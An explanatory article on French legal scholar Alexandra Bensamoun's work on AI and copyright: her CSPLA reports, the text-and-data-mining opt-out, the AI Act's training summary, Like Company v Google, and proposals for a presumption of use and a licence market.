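# Alexandra Bensamoun on AI, copyright and French AI strategy

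## Bensamoun's career and part in French AI policy

Alexandra Bensamoun is a French legal scholar, a professor of private law at Université Paris-Saclay and a regular adviser to the French government on artificial intelligence and copyright. Companies that build generative AI train their models on large collections of text, images, music and film, much of it under copyright. Bensamoun argues that human creators should keep the right to refuse this use of their work or to license it for payment, and that copyright should protect only what humans create. In the abstract of a lecture at the Collège de France, she wrote that the law should encourage "an ethical and competitive market" that pays for the cultural content it uses. She doesn't present her position as a case against AI.

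Bensamoun specialised in copyright law before she worked on AI. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Alexandra Bensamoun* (2025), a staff profile, she wrote her thesis on the dialogue between legislators and judges in copyright law, became a lecturer at Université Paris-Sud (now Paris-Saclay) in 2007 and ran its intellectual property research centre from 2013 to 2016. She then took a chair at Rennes and returned to the Saclay group in 2021. She helped develop DATAIA, the university's AI institute, and has sat on its executive committee since it opened. She also created a master's programme in intellectual property and digital law, whose students spend their second term in Quebec or Spain and leave with two degrees. Some of her other posts involve copyright protection. Université de Genève's *Alexandra Bensamoun* lists the vice-presidency of the French branch of ALAI, an international association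 of copyright specialists, and work for UNESCO on cultural diversity.

Bensamoun's main academic work on AI is *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bensamoun and Loiseau, 2026), a collective treatise in which academics each cover their own field, from liability, contracts and criminal law to health, tax, military law and cybersecurity. The first edition came out in 2019, the second in 2022, and the third runs to 593 pages. Lawyers disagree about whether AI needs a law of its own or whether existing law will do with some adjustment. The book's plan leans towards adjustment, since it covers AI's effects on the established branches of law one at a time. But the summary of the 2026 edition also presents AI as having reached a stage where the law must deal with it directly. It cites the AI Act, the EU regulation of June 2024 that imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and a Council of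 Europe convention on AI and human rights. The book therefore combines the two approaches, with new general rules on risk added to older branches of law that each adapt. Many chapters in the third edition are rewrites, which suggests that those branches have had to adapt quickly.

### Copyright and the council that advises on it

Copyright gives authors the exclusive power to authorise or forbid the use of their work. Tristan Azzi, a law professor at the Sorbonne, told a committee of MPs that French law protects a creation on two conditions, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2024). It must exist in a form that others can perceive, and it must be original, which lawyers understand as bearing the imprint of its author's personality through free and creative choices. Neighbouring rights give comparable powers to others on whom works depend, namely performers, producers,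 broadcasters and, since a 2019 EU directive, press publishers. In both cases, rights holders mostly use the power to forbid to negotiate a price.

Licensing only works if the other side negotiates. On the morning of the hearing, 20 March 2024, the French competition authority announced a €250 million fine against Google for failing to bargain in good faith with press publishers. Azzi concluded that a right which needs competition law to function is badly designed, and cautiously suggested that a plain duty to pay might replace the right to forbid. Bensamoun, at the same hearing, saw copyright and competition law as complementary and wanted to use both. The difference matters for AI because her case for licensing depends on an exclusive right that can be enforced against very large companies.

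She has made that case mostly through the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which has advised the culture minister on copyright since an order created it in July 2000. Lombard (2023) reviewed its first two decades for the ministry in *Bilan de l'activité du Conseil Supérieur de la Propriété Littéraire et Artistique*. A member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chairs the council. Thirty-nine members represent interested parties such as authors, publishers, broadcasters, online services and consumers. Bensamoun is one of ten other members, called "qualified personalities", who are mostly law professors and sit for their expertise rather than to represent a group.

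The council has no decision-making power, and a "CSPLA report" does not necessarily express its view. In its early years it worked mainly through commissions, whose members negotiated a common text. Since 2016 nearly all its reports have come from missions, in which one or two qualified people, assisted by a rapporteur, choose whom to hear and write their own conclusions. Lombard describes a commission's report as a report *of* the council and a mission's as a report *to* the council. The council may vote an opinion on a mission report but need not. All of Bensamoun's AI reports are mission reports, so their authority comes from their authors and the hearings behind them.

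Such reports can still influence legislation. Lombard credits the council's work on platform liability with directly inspiring Article 17 of the 2019 directive, which makes content-sharing platforms liable for what their users upload. Bensamoun had written on this subject with Pierre Sirinelli and Josée-Anne Bénazéraf, for a mission on how the EU's e-commerce and copyright directives fit together. I would discount Lombard's praise somewhat, because many of the roughly thirty interviews for the review were with the council's own members, including Bensamoun.

 

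Lombard recorded complaints about the council. Rights holders carry a lot of weight in it, and three of the big collecting societies, which license works and collect payment for their members, hold two seats each. Users and the digital industry could be better represented. Some critics also doubted the impartiality of experts who had worked for collecting societies. Lombard names nobody, and replies that most copyright specialists have done such work. Since 2015 the ministry has asked each prospective mission author to confirm in writing that no conflict of interest prevents them from doing the work.

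Five of Bensamoun's missions concern AI or bear directly on it. The first, with the economist Joëlle Farchy, led to a report on AI and culture in January 2020. Later reports covered text and data mining (December 2020), the AI Act's public summary of training content (December 2024), payment for the works AI systems use (June 2025, again with Farchy), and the legal status of AI output (July 2026).

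### The 2020 report on AI and culture

Bensamoun and Farchy wrote *Mission intelligence artificielle et culture* (2020) almost three years before ChatGPT's release. The report covered more than copyright. It described how film, music and publishing companies already used AI to recommend titles, predict which projects would succeed and help with creation. It then discussed the status of AI output, the status of the works that go into AI systems, and data sharing within the cultural industries. Bensamoun and Farchy heard from collecting societies, publishers, Netflix, Spotify, IBM and a start-up that generates music.

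Their example for inputs was the portrait *Edmond de Belamy*, which its makers produced with a system trained on nearly 15,000 classical portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. Such a system takes in works, breaks them down, looks for features they share and builds a model from those features. Bensamoun and Farchy thought that the EU legislator had in effect treated this kind of use as one that copyright controls. Article 4 of the 2019 directive creates an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, and an exception would be pointless if the exclusive right did not apply.

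The same article lets rights holders opt out, which restores the exclusive right, so a developer who wants to use the work needs permission. Bensamoun and Farchy therefore suggested voluntary general licences, each covering many works, to make access easy while still protecting creators. The proposal outlines most of her later position on training, though in 2020 she and Farchy offered it as a possible balance and had no licence market to examine.

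They were more reserved about compulsory data sharing, and found it tempting but unsuitable to treat cultural data as an "essential facility", the competition-law idea that a dominant firm must give rivals access to something they cannot do without. They preferred to explore contract clauses that would pass audience data back to producers, and shared databases of descriptive and legal metadata (who made a work, who owns it). They argued that smaller firms and public researchers would otherwise fall further behind companies that already hold such data in bulk.

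Their general advice, which was cautious, was to test existing law first and be ready to intervene, at least at European level, if needed. The report's opening page states that the views are those of its two authors alone. Lombard called the report a forerunner but wanted a second one that would do more than map the subject. Bensamoun later told MPs that the subject had still looked like science fiction at the time.

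### The AI Commission of 2023–2024

In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission to help put France at the forefront of the field, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, led the commission. Its fifteen members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, and Cédric O, a former digital minister. AI developers were thus well represented. Bensamoun told MPs that she was on the commission for culture and the media.

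The Commission delivered its report on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the AI Act. In the official English version, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the members make 25 recommendations and cost them at about €27 billion over five years. The largest sums would go to a European semiconductor industry (€7.7 billion) and to digital public services (€5.5 billion). They also propose a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for renting computing power, fewer administrative constraints on public researchers, easier access to health data, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. Four recommendations concern culture directly:

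| No. | Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Train the creative professions in AI | €20 million |
| 16 | Build an infrastructure that connects AI developers with holders of cultural heritage data | €35 million |
| 17 | Implement and evaluate the AI Act's transparency duties | none |
| 21 | Help culture and the media to adopt AI, and combat misinformation | €60 million |

Together these come to €115 million, about 0.4% of the plan. Culture's share of the recommendations was much larger than its share of the money, although recommendation 17, which mattered most to rights holders, needed a rule but no funding.

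The Commission based its case for transparency on the opt-out. A rights holder who cannot find out whether a developer has used a work cannot check that the developer obtained it lawfully, cannot enforce a refusal and has little to bargain with. The Commission therefore wanted developers to disclose that they had used protected material and to name a contact for rights holders. Developers could publish the details or, where confidentiality required it, give them on request to people with a legitimate interest. The Commission also wanted France to keep reviewing whether the duty should extend from general-purpose models to specialised ones, which the AI Act left out.

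The Commission's position went beyond the rights holders' case. It worried that mass opt-outs would leave models less reliable and short of French material. It also warned that if cultural data became expensive, only a few very well-funded developers could afford it. It proposed a market in what it called "white" data, which is legally safe to use. Such a market might even give Europe an edge over the United States, where courts would spend years on fair use. Whether this works depends on price. Developers value legal certainty, but a small French firm gains little from the market if it cannot afford to enter it.

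The heritage infrastructure was a first step towards such a market. Bensamoun told MPs that it would begin with material whose rights had expired, so that rights holders could learn to trust it. Later they might add protected works, register their refusals and grant paid licences. She hoped it would be running within a year. It could not simply open up the legal deposit, the copies that publishers and producers must legally give to national institutions, because depositing a copy does not give away the rights in it.

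Her testimony, one week after the report came out, is also the best evidence of her part in it. She said her first aim was to get the cultural sector heard during tense negotiations over the AI Act, and that she had argued against building an AI economy by cutting out one part of its value chain. She called it a challenge to get four cultural recommendations, plus a fifth on employment that gave culture priority, into a report about AI in general. This is her account of her own work, and the Commission describes its text as a majority consensus, so no single passage can safely be attributed to her. In the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *Commission IA*, dozens of organisations from the sector she spoke for, representing authors, producers and publishers, welcomed the report "with relief" and singled out the recommendation on transparency.

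At the hearing, Ségolène Amiot, an MP of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that only one of the 25 proposals dealt with the protection of copyright, and that it was vague. She had a point about the number, since proposal 17 is the only one of the four that is directly about copyright. She was also partly right about the vagueness, because the Commission left others to write the standards for disclosure and opt-outs.

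### The Paris summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, eleven months after the Commission reported. The summit and the report shared some subjects, but the record does not show that the report shaped the summit. The Commission had asked for a new national AI strategy by the end of June 2024 and for a diplomatic effort towards global governance. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, the President announced a third phase of the national strategy at the summit, and its outlines became clearer over the following months. The announcement came more than seven months after the Commission's deadline.

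Aghion and Bouverot presented the Commission's conclusions to parliament's office for science and technology assessment on 26 March 2024, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024) records. The office later published its own study, in which Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared about ten projects for the global governance of AI and made 18 recommendations, five of them for France to support at the summit. The Commission's ideas therefore reached people who were trying to influence the summit, but this is far from enough to show that those ideas set its agenda. The connection also concerns global governance rather than Bensamoun's work on culture.

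## Training on protected works: the opt-out and the AI Act's disclosure duty

In 2020 Bensamoun and Farchy took the text-and-data-mining exception as evidence that copyright covers AI training, and treated the opt-out as a basis for licences. By 2025 Bensamoun doubted that the exception should cover generative AI at all, and thought the opt-out barely worked. She and Julie Groffe-Charrier, a law lecturer, explained these doubts at length in *Rémunération des contenus culturels utilisés par les systèmes d’IA* (2025), the legal half of the report on payment that Bensamoun led with Farchy.

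### How the exception works

The 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers universities, research organisations and heritage institutions, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Anyone can rely on Article 4 for any purpose, including profit, and AI companies do so. France transposed Article 4 in Article L. 122-5-3 of its intellectual property code.

Article 4 is an exception to the right to control copying, so it matters only if training involves copies. A minority of legal scholars doubt that it does. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that a company cannot claim the exception and also deny that it copies anything. They cite researchers who extracted passages of books from open models. They add that even if a finished model holds no copy, someone made one to assemble the training data, and that an unlawful copy does not become lawful when one company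 passes it to another.

The developer must also have lawful access to the work. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier mention a pirate library of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million scientific articles, which a large technology company reportedly used for training. *Présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d’intelligence artificielle* (Maurel, 2026), an MP's report for the Assemblée nationale's culture committee, gives the example of Anthropic, whose use of millions of illegally downloaded books came out in a US lawsuit. If a publisher has put a novel on an open website, access to it is lawful, but copyright still protects it, so the developer needs the exception.

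The exception then applies unless the rights holder has opted out. The opt-out must be express and take an appropriate form, which for online content includes machine-readable means. A common one is robots.txt, a file listing what automated visitors to a website may collect. A developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the exception and infringes copyright if it copies the work without a licence.

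Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would in any case limit the exception to part of what AI companies do. They think it covers at most pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data, and perhaps fine-tuning, which adapts the model afterwards. They exclude retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents to answer a user's question, because the system uses those documents directly in its answer and nobody analyses them to build the model. They also doubt that the exception covers companies that only collect web pages, because the directive defines mining as analysis aimed at generating information, such as patterns or trends. The law would then differ from one stage to the next, although both sides need a single clear rule.

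### Whether the exception covers generative AI

Bensamoun chaired the council's mission on transposing the two exceptions into French law, which reported in December 2020. In 2025 she and Groffe-Charrier cited that report to support the point that nobody had understood what Article 4 would allow. Legislators had added the article by amendment, and French cultural organisations took only a moderate interest in its transposition. The organisations began to see the stakes after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they took some time to learn how much protected work had gone into such systems.

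This history explains the cultural sector's late reaction, but it is a weak legal argument, because the EU legislator knew about generative AI when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, especially for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. That duty would make little sense if training fell outside the Article 4 exception. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier themselves accept that the Act seems to provide a kind of confirmation that the exception covers training.

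Developers read the law the same way. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, told MPs in January 2026 that the exception "allows us to train". A German court also accepted that Article 4 can cover training, in the collecting society GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court found that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, so it did not need to decide whether OpenAI had respected opt-outs. A developer can therefore lose a case even if the exception covers training in principle.

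### The three-step test

Bensamoun's more serious objection is based on the three-step test, which limits the exceptions a legislator may create. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and the EU's 2001 copyright directive, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. An exception that fails any one condition fails the test. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think Article 4 probably fails when developers use it for generative AI, though they phrase their doubts about each condition as questions.

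They ask how a use can be a special case when it is "massive" and reaches everywhere. This is probably the weakest of the three doubts, because an exception can be limited to one type of act and still be used by a great many people. Scale alone does not show that the legislator defined the exception too broadly.

On normal exploitation, they point to the market that might exist without the exception. If authors could sell training licences, free training would compete with those sales. They find support in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a US fair use decision of February 2025, in which the judge considered markets that creators might develop through licensing. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* develops a similar argument from a World Trade Organization panel report of 2000. On that reading, an exception fails if the uses it permits compete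 significantly with the ways rights holders normally earn money from their work. Paying rights holders afterwards would not change that result, because compensation only becomes relevant under the third condition.

The article treats the market for training licences as real, and cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors as a sign of what licences cost. But that settlement concerned pirated books, so it is poor evidence of what a developer would pay for a licence. The argument is also somewhat circular, because developers have most reason to buy licences where they believe the law requires them, and the test is supposed to help decide whether it does.

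Another objection is that winning on this point might not help authors much. As Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* points out, a conflict with normal exploitation only removes the exception. Developers could still build systems that imitate a wide range of work by training on open-access material or licensing a few large catalogues. Authors outside those catalogues would face the same competition and receive nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who expects copyright to protect creative jobs, but a weaker one to an author whose book a developer has copied for free.

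Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier see two kinds of harm to legitimate interests. AI companies absorb works at several stages, and their systems can then produce output that imitates an artist's personal touch, possibly infringing the artist's moral right (the right to have one's authorship and the integrity of one's work respected). They also cite a study by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies with an interest in the result, which estimated that creators could lose 20% of their income within five years. Copyright does not generally protect a style, so the loss of income matters more here than the imitation, but a court would still have to decide how much of that loss comes from unlicensed training rather than from competition with a cheaper substitute.

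Maurel reproduced all three questions in his report and declined to settle whether the exception covers training.

### Why Bensamoun called the opt-out a sweet dream

On 24 February 2026 Bensamoun told MPs that the opt-out was a "doux rêve", a sweet dream. Maurel quotes the phrase and gives reasons that emerged from the hearings as a whole. Rights holders have no standard way of refusing, struggle to find out what a given crawler collects pages for, and cannot check whether a developer has respected their refusal. A copyright exception would be much easier to defend with a working opt-out, since authors who objected could exclude their works.

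Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had already described some of these problems. Press publishers complained to them that crawlers ignored refusals. Rights holders also do not control every copy of their work. A novelist who opts out on her own website cannot add an opt-out to a stranger's site that reproduces three of her chapters. Common standards would solve only part of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, mentions a shared robots.txt signal for refusing training, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. The signal would make refusals easier to express, but the novelist would still depend on the owner of the other site to use it.

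The European Commission has been considering a central register of opt-outs. Twelve member states have joined the task force working on it, with France as an observer, and the EU's intellectual property office supports the idea. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier are wary of the register. The Berne Convention forbids states from making the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on a formality, and they suspect that the opt-out may already breach that rule. If developers could treat a work's absence from the register as permission, registration would become a condition of protection. They also see little point in a register of refusals when the aim is a market in which developers ask permission first.

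They therefore prefer opt-in, the ordinary rule of copyright, and Maurel agrees. But only the EU legislator can make that change, by revising the directive or the AI Act. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier even ask whether a rule that cannot be applied should be suspended.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice raises several of these questions. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that retrieves web pages to answer questions about current events. The company claims that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred the dispute to the Court on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

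The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court. Two are about whether training reproduces the articles and, if so, whether Article 4 permits this. The other two are about whether an answer that partly matches a publisher's text reproduces that text or makes it available to the public. As Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains, the Hungarian judges also asked whether it matters that the chatbot generates its answers by predicting words from observed patterns.

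Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Judges do not have to adopt the solution an Advocate General proposes, but they usually do. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he advised them to reject the two training questions as hypothetical. He saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also noted that the press publishers' right covers only "online use" and that training is not such a use. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had warned in 2025 that the unusual facts might limit what the ruling decided, citing a commentator who thought the facts pointed to retrieval rather than training.

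In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar nevertheless discusses training and concludes that Article 4 permits it as a general rule. He agrees with Bensamoun that training involves reproduction. But he finds that the three-step test does not call for a narrower reading of the exception, because there is a special case, no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice. This is the most authoritative answer so far to the doubts in the 2025 report, and it goes against them on every condition. However, he reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical questions in later cases, and describes some of them as provisional.

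The disagreement on normal exploitation seems to be about law more than facts. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier rely on the same facts. Szpunar also holds that copyright does not protect against competition as such, and that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18 of them.

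Szpunar is also more confident than Bensamoun about the opt-out. By Cornelißen's account, he accepts both robots.txt and Google's own control for AI training as valid ways to refuse. Developers must not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical protection. He points to the training-content summary that the AI Act requires as a way for rights holders to check that developers have respected their refusals. His defence of the exception therefore depends partly on this summary, which Bensamoun considers inadequate.

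Szpunar is closer to Bensamoun on retrieval. He treats RAG as an online use of press articles, which infringes the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to use. Publishers can block the bots, but Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same ones for its search engine, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel thinks this undermines the opinion's claim that publishers are in a strong bargaining position. A publisher that refuses risks losing readers, and the chatbot can use another publisher's articles instead.

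Google welcomed the opinion as recognition that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. Some copyright scholars fear a ruling that restricts training too much. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and revenue sharing. This objection also applies to Bensamoun's programme, since a licence market helps authors only if some of the money reaches them.

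AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that the judgment should come within about six months of the opinion, so by around May 2027. If the judges follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not answer the training questions, and any ruling on the three-step test will have to come in another case.

### The summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. According to Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and take account of trade secrets. For example, it could list the main datasets and describe the other sources in words.

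Bensamoun generally supports European regulation of AI. She and Groffe-Charrier want the EU to find a middle way between American deregulation and Chinese over-regulation, and they reject the idea that it must choose between regulation and innovation. But she told MPs that the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" bore "the stigmata of lobbying". A summary leaves things out by definition, and a rights holder needs to know whether a particular work was used for training.

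Her December 2024 report to the council dealt with the summary. In November 2024 the culture minister, Rachida Dati, had already told her EU counterparts that France would watch how the transparency duty worked in practice. Spain, Italy and Portugal called for full transparency in May 2025. In June 2025 Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier wrote that a demanding template for the summary would ensure that rights holders could prove their case, and so help to create a market. They were not optimistic, because the draft code of practice for the Act seemed to them to favour AI companies.

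The European Commission published both documents in July 2025. The code of practice is voluntary. Its copyright chapter, which neither Meta nor xAI signed, asks providers to adopt a compliance policy and describe it in a single document. Maurel finds these commitments vague and regrets that the chapter does not encourage licences. A coalition of rights holders' organisations called the result a betrayal of the Act's objectives.

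Under the template, providers list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or the top 1,000, whichever is lower, so the limit of 1,000 applies once they have scraped more than 20,000 domains. A large provider that scraped 1,000,000 domains would therefore name 100,000 of them, while a smaller firm would name 1,000.

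A novelist may want to know whether a provider used one of her books. If the text came from a small site outside the top 10%, the summary does not list the site's domain. If it came from a large site, the summary lists the domain but not the pages or works taken from it, so she would learn only that the provider collected something from a site with millions of pages. She cannot tell in either case whether the provider respected her opt-out, although Szpunar refers her to the summary for this check.

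The template has some merit. It ranks domains by volume, so the listed 10% may account for most of the scraped text, and even a list of every domain would not identify individual books. Recital 107 does not call for a list of individual works either. But trade secrets do not obviously explain the cut-off, because under the recital they are a reason to limit technical detail, while the cut-off limits which domains are listed. Maurel could find no clear reason for the 10% figure.

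In March 2026 the European Parliament called for full transparency about the protected works that developers use, which would require new EU legislation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the existing duties since August 2026. Strict enforcement would do little for the novelist, because a provider only has to name the top 10% of its domains to comply with this part of the template. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had anticipated weak disclosure and proposed that courts presume a work was used once there are serious signs of it.

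## Proving use and paying for it: the presumption and the licence market

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier's 2025 report focuses on the difficulty of proving that AI developers have used protected works. Without that proof, rights holders can neither sue nor bargain. They see this as a threat to two fundamental rights, property and access to a court, because copyright has very little practical value when nobody can prove use. They also find it paradoxical that some developers say their training data contains nothing under copyright but plead trade secrecy when asked to show it. If developers are worried about competitors seeing what the data contains, a court or mediator can examine it in confidence, and most of the report's proposals are meant to make that possible.

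### Talks, a charter and a mediator

The first step would be talks between the two sides, and the government opened some in April 2025. The talks might produce a non-binding charter of good practice, with a promise to negotiate in good faith, standard confidentiality agreements and an indicative price guide. Maurel wrote a year later that the talks had failed, which he took as a sign of how unequal the two sides were.

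The next step up is an AI mediator, modelled on the ones France already has for music, books and cinema. A rights holder with reason to suspect that a developer had used their work would apply to the mediator, who could ask the developer for information. The developer could not cite trade secrecy as a reason to withhold it, but everyone involved would have to keep it confidential. The mediator would have three months to bring the parties to an agreement. Mediation would be optional, but the rights holder could cite a refusal to disclose as evidence in a later trial. Without a consequence like this, an unwilling developer could ignore the mediator as easily as the charter.

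French law already has two ways to obtain evidence early, but neither suits the problem well. Under Article 145 of the civil procedure code, a judge can order an investigation before any trial. To get one without warning the other side, the applicant must show that a dispute is coming and that surprise is necessary, but a formal letter of complaint may already have alerted the other side. The other procedure, a seizure specific to intellectual property, requires proof that every work concerned is original, which is manageable for one novel but perhaps impossible for a catalogue of 100,000 songs.

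### The presumption of use

Some rights holders had been asking for a presumption based on resemblance, under which a court would assume that a developer had used a work if the output looked like it. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier thought this too crude. If a faint resemblance is enough, the presumption nearly always applies. If the court requires a close resemblance, the claimant has to prove something close to infringement in the output, and the presumption adds little. It might even reward developers for copying more, since each work leaves a fainter trace in a larger body of data. Resemblance also does little to show whose neighbouring rights are at stake when dozens of performers have recorded the same song.

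Their version requires "serious" signs of use, and they list seven examples:

- crawlers visited the protected content;
- public datasets used for training contain protected works of the same kind;
- the output resembles the work;
- the output credits a rights holder, even wrongly;
- the developer admitted using protected content, in public or in another lawsuit;
- the system can produce content in the manner of the work or its author;
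- the developer refused to disclose evidence to the mediator.

The list is open, so judges could add to it as the technology changes. Once the signs are serious enough, the court presumes that the AI system used the work at some stage of its data supply to generate content, and the developer has to prove otherwise.

Suppose a novelist finds her book in a pirate library, and a developer has admitted in an American lawsuit to training a model on files from that library. If she sues in France, she has to prove that she holds the rights, that the library held the book and that the developer made the admission. The court could reasonably find these signs serious and presume that the developer used her book. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with its records, which might show that it downloaded only part of the library, without her book. A court-appointed expert could examine the records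 in confidence. If the developer kept no records or refuses to produce them, the presumption stands.

At that point the court has presumed only that the developer used her work, and it still has to decide whether the use infringed her copyright. The developer may invoke the text-and-data-mining exception, though it is hard to claim lawful access to a pirate copy. It may also argue that French law does not apply because it did the copying in the United States, and the presumption doesn't help her answer that argument. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier thought the territorial question was complex enough to need its own study, which the council assigned to Tristan Azzi.

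Her case would be much weaker if her only evidence were a chatbot's pastiche of her style. A model can pick up a style from reviews, quotations and imitators without processing the novel. Jean Bodart, an MP who supported the later bill, made roughly this objection to treating style as a sign. A judge who must find *serious* signs can reject such a claim, which is a good reason to keep the adjective.

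French copyright law already has similar presumptions. The person under whose name a work appears counts as its author unless someone proves otherwise. Since a 1993 ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, a company that exploits a work can also be presumed to own the rights when it sues an infringer. These precedents are helpful up to a point, but both concern who holds the right, while the new presumption concerns what the defendant did.

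In a closer parallel, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that national judges could infer that a vaccine was defective, and had caused an illness, from signs that were serious, specific and consistent. The victim still had to establish those signs, and the judge remained free to weigh them. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier conclude that a member state may create the presumption of use on its own if it respects the same limits. Article 1382 of the French civil code already lets judges draw such inferences where the law allows any form of proof. A statute would make the outcome more predictable, which would give developers more reason to buy a licence before anyone sued.

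### Group actions and disclosure orders

Few individual authors can afford to sue a large AI company, so Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier propose a group action that collecting societies, unions and associations could bring for people in a similar position. Anyone could still sue alone. An April 2025 law had just created a common system for group actions, and that system might already cover such cases.

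They would also let a claimant who made unauthorised use plausible ask the court to order evidence from the developer, or from whoever supplied it with the content. The order could go no further than necessary, and the judge would protect trade secrets and draw conclusions from a failure to respond. The idea draws partly on American discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and on the EU's 2024 directive on defective products. In a dispute about one identifiable book, a disclosure order may well work better than the presumption, because it can show whether the developer used the book. The presumption matters more when the developer has lost its records or will not hand them over.

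### The market they want

All of this is meant to push developers towards licences, which were still scarce. Maurel mentions OpenAI's agreement with *Le Monde* in March 2024 and Mistral's with Agence France-Presse in January 2025, and found almost none outside the press. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier compare six ways of organising payment:

| Model | Who gives permission | Their view |
|---|---|---|
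| Individual licence | The rights holder | The main model |
| Voluntary collective management | A collecting society that the rights holder has chosen | A complement |
| Extended collective licence | A society, whose contract also covers non-members | Legally uncertain and premature |
| Compulsory collective management | A society, for everyone | Rejected |
| Statutory licence | The law, in return for payment | Rejected |
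| Compensated exception | Nobody; payment makes up for the harm | Rejected |

Their main criterion is consent. Rights holders already feel dispossessed, and the last two models would pay them without letting them refuse. The legal argument is stronger. In March 2025, in a case about the Belgian national orchestra, the Court of Justice held that a state could not transfer performers' exclusive rights by regulation without their prior consent, unless an exception in the directives allowed it. France therefore cannot create a compensated exception for AI on its own.

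The EU could create a statutory licence for AI, but Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier doubt that it should. Public libraries can lend books under a statutory licence because the public benefits from access to culture, and people can make private copies partly because policing them would invade their privacy. Helping a commercial activity grow is not a comparable reason. A standard payment would also treat a sought-after work and an obscure one alike.

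They reject compulsory collective management because it would impose an unfamiliar system on some sectors and, they think, is incompatible with the exclusive right. An extended licence is allowed only where getting individual permissions is so costly and difficult that deals are unlikely, and they think it is too early to say that of a market that has barely started. This is a fair point for 2025, but it gets weaker each year that a market doesn't develop.

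A study for the European Parliament, which the news site Contexte circulated in June 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. It called individual licensing "unworkable at the scale and speed of AI training" and proposed an EU exception for training, with a right to payment that authors could not waive. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, citing the US Copyright Office, concede that negotiation costs more than a statutory licence, but reply that collecting societies can reduce the cost by negotiating for many people at once. That works for music, where such societies are strong, but it is less clear that it would work for sectors that hardly use them.

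In the economic half of the report, Farchy and Blain (2025) also put less weight on individual contracts. They observe that copyright treats each work as a distinct object, while AI companies need enormous volumes of data, so the usual ways of granting permission and paying for works can be a poor fit. They call for pragmatic, large-scale solutions that still respect intellectual property principles, and consider a marketplace as a complement to direct negotiation.

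The economists also describe a loss that licences would not fully cover. They see the real disruption as AI output competing with whole professions, whether or not it resembles anyone's work. Their example is translation, where the rate for a 1,500-character page had fallen from about €21 to €17 or €18. A translator may lose commissions to a system that never processed her translations, and no licence would compensate her. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept that a contract can hardly account for such effects on employment, and leave them mostly to public policy.

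### Fees, past use and intermediaries

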